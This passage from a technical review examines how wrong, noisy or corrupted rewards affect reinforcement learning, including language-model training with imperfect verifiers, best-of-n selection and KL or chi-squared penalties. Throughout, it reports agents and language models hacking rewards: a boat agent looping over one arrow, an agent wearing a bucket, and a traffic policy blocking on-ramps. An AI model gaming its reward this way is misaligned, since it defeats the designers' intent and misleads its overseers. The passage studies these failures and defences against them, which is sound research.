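The damage also depends on how low the corrupt state's true reward is. Mancuso and colleagues used a similar grid in which the true reward rises from 6 to 10 as the agent nears its goal, and two corner tiles show a reward of 11 but have a true reward of 6. They trained an agent on the observed rewards with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. It collected an observed reward of 73 per episode but a true reward of 48, while an agent trained on the true rewards collected 64. The first agent therefore lost a quarter of the available reward, compared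 with almost all of it on the other grid. It reached its wrong solution in about 5,400 episodes, whereas the second agent needed about 31,400 to reach the right one. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these counts are noisy, but a plausible reason for the difference is that walking straight to a corner is simpler to learn than the route to the goal. An error can therefore attract an agent because it is easy to reach as well as because its observed reward is high.

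Agents that use neural networks behave in much the same way. Leike and colleagues built a grid version of the boat race, in which an agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so stepping back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing laps. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to do this and to wear the bucket in the tomato garden. Both needed a fair amount of tuning before they maximised even the visible reward, so an agent has to be reasonably good at optimising before it will find and exploit such an error. Leike and colleagues also point out that a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it. Taking the bucket off would lower the agent's reward, whereas an agent that can't find its way to the goal earns more by learning how.

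### What the argument depends on

Both theorems are about the worst environment in a class. In the high-regret theorem, that environment has a corrupt state where the agent will settle, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge would be very unlikely if corrupt states were scattered at random. If every state, corrupt or not, were equally likely to have the highest reading, the agent would settle in a corrupt state with probability q/n, and its expected loss to corruption would be at most q/n per step. For one corrupt tile in 25, that is 4%, the same as for the classifier.

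Even without bad luck, an agent is likely to choose a corrupted reward when errors can be large and there are many states to choose from. Suppose a robot can work in any of 1,000 rooms, each with its own sensor. Each sensor independently has a 1% chance of failing, and a failed sensor is equally likely to stick at 0 or at 1. Working sensors always read below 1. The chance that no sensor is stuck at 1 is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%. A robot that tries every room and settles where the reading is highest will therefore choose a room with a broken sensor more than 99% of the time. Nobody placed the faults, and they are as likely to lower a reading as to raise it, but choosing the highest reading selects the ones that raise it.

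The fact that the theorem describes the worst case matters more for the Bayesian agent. By construction, its policy earns the most true reward on average across the environments it considers possible, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. It does badly in an environment where its favourite room is nearly worthless and the worst-looking room is the best, but it may have had good reason to consider that environment unlikely. The theorem shows that treating reward as evidence does not guarantee good performance, but it does not show that such an agent would usually fail.

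A later result avoids the worst case in a different way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 about proxy rewards, which stand in for the true reward. A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies, such as all those that mix actions in any proportion, then every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equal. This holds in every environment, without anyone choosing where the errors fall. But the theorem guarantees only that a harmful switch exists. The loss may be tiny, and the switch may never happen in training. Skalse and colleagues also proved that for a finite set of policies, there is generally some imperfect proxy that can't be hacked.

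The high-regret theorem also assumes that the agent visits every state, so it finds any state whose reading is too high. The grid simulation easily met this condition, since a million steps allow an average of 40,000 per tile. A robot that never tries the shower won't be misled by it, so the danger from rare errors should increase with the amount of exploration. But exploring less doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can come across an error early and miss the intended solution. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that, in a text version of the boat race, models discovered the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a full lap. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens in large systems, which cannot visit every state and have to generalise from the ones they have seen.

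The ability to stay put also matters, because it lets the agent collect the wrong reward at every step. Everitt and colleagues admit that few realistic environments allow this. If the robot had to leave the shower after each reading and spend nine steps getting back, the shower would be much less attractive. The boat could not collect points while staying still, but it found a loop short enough to have nearly the same effect.

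Perhaps the most important assumption is that a corrupted state gives the same wrong reward on every visit, so averaging over visits can't remove the error. If the shower sensor instead read 1 on one visit in ten and 0 otherwise, its average would be 0.1, and the robot would soon leave for a kitchen worth 0.9. If it read 1 on 95% of visits, the average would be 0.95 and the robot would stay. Random errors are therefore harmless in the long run if the averages leave the best policy unchanged. If the averages do change the best policy, a designer who knows the error rates can still correct the rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) does with a method that Natarajan and colleagues developed for labels.

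Errors that are malicious but temporary are also manageable. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, let an adversary choose the rewards, and even the transitions, in C of the agent's episodes. Their algorithm does not need to know C. The bound on its regret grows with C and has a main term of roughly (C + 1)√(SAT) for S states, A actions and T steps in total. If C stays the same while training continues, the average regret per step falls towards zero. A simple error that never goes away can be harder to handle than a malicious one that affects only a few episodes. A faulty shower sensor, for example, is faulty in every episode, so C equals the number of episodes. The bound then exceeds all the reward the agent could ever earn, and so guarantees nothing.

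A corruption function that the agent can change through its own actions could be worse than a fixed one. For example, the agent might build a device that controls what its sensors see. Everitt and colleagues leave this case open.

The theorems also assume that the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing it sees elsewhere can contradict a reading that is too high. Everitt and colleagues show that the true rewards become learnable if enough other states provide information about each one. Mancuso and colleagues detect corrupt rewards by assuming that the true reward changes only gradually from one state to its neighbours, while corrupt rewards differ sharply from those nearby. On their grid, a tile that reads 11 next to one that reads 7 breaks the rule that neighbours differ by at most 1. Their algorithm finds such tiles and replaces their readings with cautious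 estimates based on the uncorrupted tiles. The agent then earned the full 64, although it needed nearly twice as many episodes as one trained on the true rewards. The method requires knowing how quickly the true reward can change, and it would miss an error that rises smoothly over a whole region.

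## The case that wrong rewards behave like noisy labels

In the cases where a wrong reward ruined an agent, the error stayed in one place, such as the lagoon, the shower or a single tile, and the agent could go there. Suppose instead that a verifier errs at random, accepting 10% of wrong responses and rejecting 20% of right ones regardless of their content. The policy then can't find a kind of wrong response that passes more often than others. It can learn from the verdicts only that right responses pass more often than wrong ones. Wrong rewards should therefore slow learning, as random wrong labels do, without changing what the policy eventually learns.

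### Random errors shrink the signal

Let the true reward r be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let FPR and FNR be the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. A wrong response passes with probability FPR and a right one with probability 1 − FNR. One equation covers both:

expected observed reward = FPR + J · r, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

This has the same form as Angluin and Laird's equation for noisy labels, a constant plus a scaled-down copy of the quantity of interest. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

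With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. A wrong response earns 0.1 on average and a right one earns 0.8. If a quarter of the responses in a large group are right, the average reward is 0.275, so right responses score 0.525 above the average and wrong ones 0.175 below it. With a perfect verifier, these differences would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors shrink both to 70% of their clean values. The constant 0.1 is part of every response's expected reward, so subtracting the group average removes it. The expected update therefore points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier and is 70% as large.

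GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the gap between right and wrong responses J/σ. In the example, the gap falls from 2.31 to 1.57, which is 68% of its clean value. The gap shrinks proportionally more on hard questions. If the model answers only 2% of its attempts correctly, about six out of seven accepted responses are wrong, and the gap falls from 7.14 to 2.20. Right responses still score higher on average, but the model needs many more attempts to learn the difference.

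### Rate and fate

*Rate or Fate?* turns this into an equation for how a model changes during training. Let w be the share of the model's responses to a question that are wrong, and η the learning rate. In the simplest version,

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)².

Unless the model is always right or always wrong, every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way w moves. If J is positive, w falls towards 0. If J is zero, w doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, w rises towards 1. The paper concludes that as long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the final result. With J = 0.5, the model should need roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

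In the same analysis, while J is positive, the probability of the most common wrong responses falls fastest, and the remaining ones become evenly distributed. The Q-learning agent on the grid instead settled on a single error. The results differ because the analysis assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of passing.

The estimate of "twice as many steps" can be too low late in training. With a perfect verifier, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so cutting it a hundredfold takes about ten times as long. With any false negatives, w shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the same reduction takes about a hundred times as long. The last few wrong responses stand out less when some right responses are also marked wrong.

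To test the theory, the researchers trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs while varying the verifier's error rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but J alone did not determine the score. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model finished at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. Neither run caught up with the clean-reward run in the training time allowed.

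*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried to close such a gap with more compute. It trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics and increased the number of responses per question, but the accuracy gap persisted. Increasing the number of responses is not quite the same as training for longer. In the theory, extra responses reduce random variation from sampling but do not change J.

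Random errors can also change the final result if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as GRPO often does. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the final accuracy is then lower than with clean rewards, but still above the starting accuracy. The size of the difference depends on the penalty's weight. For a model that starts at 20% accuracy, with the error rates used above and a penalty weight of 1, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 51% with noisy rewards and 68% with clean ones. With a weight of 0.1, both are above 99.9%.

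### When the whole group is wrong

Verifiers often make several mistakes on the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight responses, though part of this may reflect how hard the questions are. In its most extreme form, such clustering does less damage than scattered errors.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, consider a verifier that, with probability p, reverses its verdict on every response in a group. Each reward r becomes 1 − r. A response that was 0.75 above the group average is now 0.75 below it, and the standard deviation is the same, so every advantage A becomes exactly −A. On average, the advantage is

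(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, this is (1 − 2p)A = 0.6A. The factor 1 − 2p also equals J when both error rates are p. The expected update keeps its direction for any p below one half. The result is exact, even with GRPO's normalisation and small groups.

Errors on individual responses do not cancel as neatly, because each group's advantages depend on that group's own standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong. Reversing the whole group gives eight rewards of 1, so every advantage is still zero and the model learns nothing false. If each verdict instead has a 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong response is marked correct. A single response marked correct gets a large positive advantage. These advantages average out to zero over many groups, but each such update still pushes the model towards an arbitrary wrong response.

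Clipping complicates both cases. GRPO stops raising a response's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, and stops lowering it once it has shrunk by a set proportion. Reversing a verdict changes which limit applies, so the resulting update may not be the exact opposite of the correct one. *Rate or Fate?* calculates that this matters little when the steps are small. Plesner and colleagues also apply a fixed penalty to responses without a proper code block. This penalty does not flip with the other rewards, so a group that contains such a response does not reverse exactly.

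### Correcting for known error rates

If designers know the error rates, they can restore the signal to its full size with the method that *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* borrowed from work on labels. The designer tabulates the chance that each true reward appears as each observed reward, then solves for substitute rewards whose averages equal the true ones. With only two possible rewards, the substitute is

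(observed reward − FPR) / J.

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0. As with labels, the correction adds variability, and the corrected rewards become very noisy as J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, approaches zero.

Rewards on a continuous scale must first be binned. Finer bins reduce rounding error but leave more probabilities to estimate. With more than two levels of reward, random errors can also change which action looks best. If a true reward of 2 appears as 0 60% of the time, its observed average is 0.8, which is less than a reward of 1 that always appears correctly. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to this kind of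 noise.

GRPO needs a different procedure. The substitute reward is the observed reward minus one constant, divided by another. GRPO then subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, which removes both changes if J is positive. Correcting the rewards before normalising them therefore gives the same advantages as not correcting them. Gupta and Joshi note that recent methods make the correction after normalisation.

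*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one correction that uses both error rates and another that needs only the false negative rate (FNR). One rate can be enough if, for example, each accepted response gets a weight of FNR and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − FNR), here 0.2 and −0.8. A right response is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong one is accepted 10% of the time, so its average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore leaves right responses alone on average and pushes wrong ones down, whatever the false positive rate is, as long as J is positive.

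The false negative rate is also easier to measure during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a version in which a small second verifier checks about 10% of the responses the first one rejected. With artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming by correcting for the estimated error rates of their reward models. Artificial noise had lowered their scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their setup probably accounts for part of this loss, which looks far worse than a slowdown in learning, because they trained for a fixed time, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and without clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the uncorrected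 score by about 6 points.

### Experiments with random flips

The most striking evidence that training can tolerate wrong rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, without a penalty for diverging from the starting model. They reversed the rewards for every response to a randomly chosen share of the questions. The model began at about 5% on MATH-500, a standard test, and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. It still reached 72.02% with 40% of questions reversed, but training collapsed at 50%.

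The boundary matches the theory, since J is 0.2 at a flip rate of 40% and zero at 50%. It is more surprising that the model came close to the clean result within 150 steps, because at a J of 0.2 learning might be expected to be about five times slower. Lv and colleagues suggest that responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them helps somewhat. To test this, they rewarded the model for phrases such as "first, I need to" and ignored its answers. It peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the rise from 5% therefore seems to need no check on correctness, so the final score is a rather crude measure of how much damage the noise did.

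Other models tolerate much less. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen on open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The Qwen model trained with the most accurate reward model had a net lead of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% accurate reward model, but 25% over the one trained with the least accurate. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that were closer together, so its errors may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

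They had reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips on individual responses to slow learning without much affecting the final result. Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and scored them on another 90 problems with an uncorrupted verifier. The table gives the best average reward, where 100 means passing every test.

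| What flips, with 10% probability | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Every result in a group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for one response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Each test result separately | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flips that differed between responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flips shared by the group lowered them by at most 1.4. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but their direction fits the argument about normalisation.

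Plesner and colleagues varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen. Scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean result at rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The true loss at 20% could be larger than 1 point, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

They also replaced the tests with language models acting as judges, which predicted whether each program would pass. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 87.1, and the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 70.4. The judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made, so this comparison can't establish which difference caused the gap in scores.

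In the controlled experiments, the researchers made a new random choice of which verdicts to reverse each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem with reversed verdicts on one pass would probably have correct ones on the next. Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not model errors that persist, such as when a test suite accepts the same faulty program every time.

### Answer keys that stay wrong

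Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to the evidence for tolerance partly because Lv and colleagues' random flips do not reproduce the errors of practical verifiers. These verifiers usually follow fixed rules, so a wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdict on every pass.

Zhu and Kang also checked a set of mathematics problems whose answer keys were a model's own answers that had been marked wrong. Earlier work had treated all of these keys as wrong and reported large gains from training on them. In a sample of 20 keys, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and manual checks to find and remove the correct keys, which made up 16.4% of the total.

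They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than with clean keys, and no better than with a reward given only for putting the answer in a box. When they mixed wrong keys with right ones, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points at 10% wrong to 9.8 at 100%. At 50%, neither Cai and colleagues' correction nor several other improved algorithms did much better than plain GRPO.

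Corrections that assume random errors can't be expected to work when the errors come from wrong answer keys. If half the keys are wrong, the verifier's J is 1 on the questions with correct keys. On the others it rejects every right response, so J is zero or negative. The average J doesn't describe either group, because the verifier will still reject right responses to a question with a wrong key on every later pass.

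The theory can also underestimate performance. When every answer key is wrong, the equation predicts that the model will get worse on every question where it can produce the listed answer. But on new questions, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose above its starting level, although its accuracy with several attempts did not. The equation treats each question separately, whereas accuracy on new questions depends on what carries over from training, such as the habit of giving an answer in the expected form.

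Answer keys with random integers did more harm, lowering the model's accuracy below its starting level. This may be because a response that matches such a key by luck is usually the only match in its group. In a group of 16, a single match has an advantage of about +3.9, so training strongly rewards lucky guesses.

Human errors had a similar effect to the synthetic mistakes. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. Training on the original version gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on a corrected one.

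Active wrong keys, which the model sometimes matches, reinforce wrong answers. Inactive wrong keys, which it never matches, only waste questions, but that can still reduce how much the model improves. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with inactive wrong keys. Its average score on six tests rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong, 38.7% when 30% were wrong and 36.1% when 50% were wrong.

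They also found a reason for optimism. Early in training, the model's most common answers to mislabelled questions became more accurate at about the same rate as its answers to correctly labelled ones. Learning from a right key improves reasoning in general, and this helps on the questions with wrong keys too. The effect resembles Rolnick and colleagues' explanation for digits, in which updates from right labels add up. Yang and colleagues' theorem says that right answers keep gaining as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

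γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where γ measures how much an update on one question helps with another, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and incorrectly labelled questions. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The theorem also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the one in the wrong key.

Later in training, accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind, so Yang and colleagues replace a key with the model's most common answer if that answer is stable and becoming more frequent. With half of the keys wrong and inactive, this raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as with 10% wrong. The gains were similar for active keys, averaging 3.9 points across all noise levels.

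How much one question helps with another probably depends on what the model already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models learned well despite wrong answer keys in mathematics and science, which had featured heavily in their earlier training. On less familiar graph puzzles, Qwen got worse once half of the keys were wrong, as Llama did in mathematics. Llama's reward during training rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong keys, which suggests that it was memorising the keys. After more training on mathematical text and worked solutions, a Llama model could also learn from noisy rewards.

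Earlier training also matters in a dispute over gains from completely random rewards. J is zero for such rewards, so a model should learn nothing from them, yet Gupta and Joshi cite a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer test. Some researchers attribute the gains to clipping, which may amplify the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Others think the test problems were in its training data, and a third group credits the model's strength, since some non-Qwen models gain too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports the second explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only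 correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains. The cause remains unsettled, but none of the explanations involves the model learning from random rewards which answers are right, so the gains are poor evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates noise.

### A limited amount of corruption

Errors that aren't random can still be manageable if there are few enough of them. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for bandits, which are repeated choices between options with unknown average rewards, such as slot machines. An adversary may alter the rewards in any round. The total corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's reward in that round.

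A learner can protect itself by keeping a machine until its losses exceed what the adversary could have caused. If C is unknown, the learner can run several copies of its algorithm and let some of them see only a small random sample of rounds, which will contain few of the altered ones. Lykouris and colleagues extended this work to Markov decision processes, with a bound in which C multiplies the ordinary regret. Later algorithms replaced the product with a sum, so regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T + C, ignoring factors such as the number of actions. With a million rounds and a C of 1,000, this is about 2,000, or 0.002 per round.

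In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to C. For about C rounds, the adversary can make two different sets of machines look identical, and whatever the learner does will be wrong for one of them. But wrong labels also cause a proportional loss. If an adversary corrupts 1% of rounds, the learner loses around 1% of the available reward in the long run, just as a classifier loses about one point of accuracy when 1% of its inputs have wrong labels.

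The comparison fails when the same machine is always faulty, because C then grows as fast as T, as it did with the faulty shower sensor. Counting only the rewards the learner receives doesn't restore the guarantee, because a learner that keeps choosing the faulty machine receives a wrong reward every time.

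## The case that what matters is who chooses the data

The Q-learning agent lost nearly everything to one corrupt tile in 25, whereas a classifier with one wrong label in 25 would lose 4 percentage points, because only the agent could choose to stay where the signal was wrong. A third view holds that this choice is the main difference between the two cases. On this view, errors stay small when someone else has fixed the situations a learner faces, and can grow when the learner selects them. Supervised learners mostly work with fixed data and reinforcement learning agents mostly select their own, but some supervised methods select their data and some reinforcement learning methods use fixed data. These exceptions help test whether the trouble comes from the type of learning or from the choice of data.

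### How far an error can grow

Suppose designers have checked a reward on some reference data, such as a training set or the behaviour of an earlier policy. Let ρ(x) be the share of the reference data in situation x, μ(x) the share of its time that the new policy spends there, and e(x) the gap between observed and true reward. The average error on the reference data is ε = Σ ρ(x) e(x). For the new policy it is

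Σ μ(x) e(x) = Σ ρ(x) · [μ(x)/ρ(x)] · e(x) ≤ B · ε,

where B is the largest value of μ(x)/ρ(x). If the policy visits no situation more than B times as often as the reference data do, its average error is at most B times the reference error.

If the reference data cover all 25 tiles of the grid equally, the reference error is 0.04, because the corrupt tile has an error of 1 and the others have none. A policy that stays on the corrupt tile visits it 25 times as often as the reference data do, so B = 25 and the limit on its error is 25 × 0.04 = 1, which equals its actual error. A classifier's inputs come in the same proportions as its training data, so B = 1 and the error remains 0.04. When the postcode reader was moved to a country where crossed sevens were ten times as common, B rose to 10 and its loss grew tenfold.

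A label also scores every possible answer at once, whereas a reward scores only the answer the agent gave. In language model training, B is usually 1 for the queries but can be very large for the responses. If the starting model writes a certain response once in a million attempts and the trained model always writes it, B is a million.

The same reasoning limits regret to 2Bε when the rewards are off by ε on average over the reference data, as long as neither the agent's policy nor the best policy exceeds the factor B. The earlier limit of 2ε applies when every reward is within ε of the truth.

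B depends entirely on the one situation where the policy's share has grown the most. The chi-squared divergence instead averages the growth over everything the policy does:

χ² = Σ μ(x) · [μ(x)/ρ(x) − 1].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average error is at most

√[(1 + χ²) · Σ ρ(x) e(x)²].

For a policy that stays on the corrupt tile, χ² is 24 and the mean squared error on the reference data is 0.04, so the limit is again √(25 × 0.04) = 1. The chi-squared limit is looser for the classifier, at 0.2 instead of 0.04, but much tighter when small errors are everywhere. Suppose every reward is off by 0.05, and a policy spends a tenth of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the reference data. B is then 100, so the limit based on B is 5, which is useless, while the chi-squared limit is about 0.16.

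Both formulas give upper limits, and a policy can move a long way without harm if the rewards are accurate where it ends up. But in the worst case no method can do much better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that uses an imperfect reward model to pick responses from a language model. Let C stand for 1 + χ², measured for the good policy that the method is trying to match. They prove that for any C from 16 up to the largest value possible, there are cases where the method falls short of that policy by at least

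¼ · √(C × mean squared error on the reference data).

With a mean squared error of 0.01 and a C of 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A reward model can therefore look accurate on the reference data and still lead to a large shortfall, because the best responses may be rare in that data.

### Choosing the best of many samples

The simplest case that crosses the line is best-of-n selection, which doesn't train the policy. A language model writes n responses to a query, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A response can be selected only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single sample, so B is at most n.

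Picking the highest reading from n randomly drawn tiles of the grid works the same way, even though no policy is updated. The chance of ending up on the corrupt tile is 4% for one draw, 34% for 10, 64% for 25 and 98% for 100, so the single error determines nearly every outcome when n is large.

The reward model in this procedure is usually trained by supervised learning on a fixed set of human comparisons. When it only predicts which of two ordinary responses people prefer, its mistakes make it slightly less accurate. They do far more harm once its scores determine which response is selected. This supports the third view rather well, since the errors haven't changed and no reinforcement learning has taken place.

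More samples also make a good response more likely to appear. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that the loss is at most about

C/n + √(n × mean squared error).

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises, so there is a best number of samples. They also construct cases where the loss grows as the second term predicts. In their experiments on school mathematics, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this rise and fall as one of four possible patterns for true reward, which may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

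Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier measured the rise and fall in detail. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, which meant they always knew the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against the smaller models.

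They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[μ(x)/ρ(x)] over what the policy does. For best-of-n it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or roughly 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls after that. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples and then checked it with up to 60,000.

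If true quality and the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of each other, harder selection would always raise the true score, though by less than the reward model's score. Since the true score eventually fell, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did before the gold score peaked, but the relationship between observed and gold scores was similar for the two methods. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods exploit errors, even though scores change smoothly with it within each method.

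Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 · min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)]),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given query. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. A designer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M, which is slow. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

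Their experiments covered this range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve fitted the peak gold scores well, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. They also drew labels at random according to how close the two responses were in quality, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The trend remained, but the fit was slightly worse. Wrong labels in a reward model's training data seem to behave much like other label noise, even when the model's scores are later used for selection. But these reversals were mostly between responses of similar quality, so they are milder than a mistake that makes one type of bad response look excellent.

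### Keeping the policy close to known behaviour

If errors grow with distance from the reference data, designers can protect the true reward by limiting that distance. Quantilisation, which samples from the top share of a reference policy's options, caps B directly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) use the chi-squared divergence instead. They assume only that the observed and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions of some base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward below the base policy's.

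Their main theorem has a short proof. Express both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average. The observed reward then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has a variance of 1 − r² and no correlation with the true reward under the base policy. When the policy shifts by χ², the remainder can contribute at most √[(1 − r²)χ²] to the observed gain. The rest must come from the true reward, so

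true gain ≥ (1/r) · [observed gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a χ² of 1 and an observed gain of 0.9 standard deviations has a true gain of at least 0.375. For a policy with a χ² of 4 and a higher observed gain of 1.1, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.125, so that policy may have made things worse.

Here χ² is calculated from how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Language model developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions in each state, which can miss large changes in where the policy ends up. If a policy doubles the probability of one action at each of 20 steps, say from 50% to 100%, it becomes about a million times as likely to reach the state those actions lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues observed a similar effect in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than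 the base policy drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a gain in true reward.

They compared penalties in five tasks with faulty rewards. In the traffic task, for example, the reward was average speed, and the policy trained without a penalty raised it by blocking motorway on-ramps. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

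| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The chatbot's only state before it responds is the query, so penalising actions is enough. In every task, the policy without a penalty did worse than the base policy, and the policy with the chi-squared penalty did better than the base policy. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, and a designer who can't see the true reward may have trouble finding that strength. However, the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

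Any such limit also restricts good policies. If B can be at most 5 on the grid, no policy can spend more than 20% of its time on the corrupt tile, but none can spend more than 20% on a goal tile either. The limit depends only on where the reference data are, so it applies equally to good discoveries and errors.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

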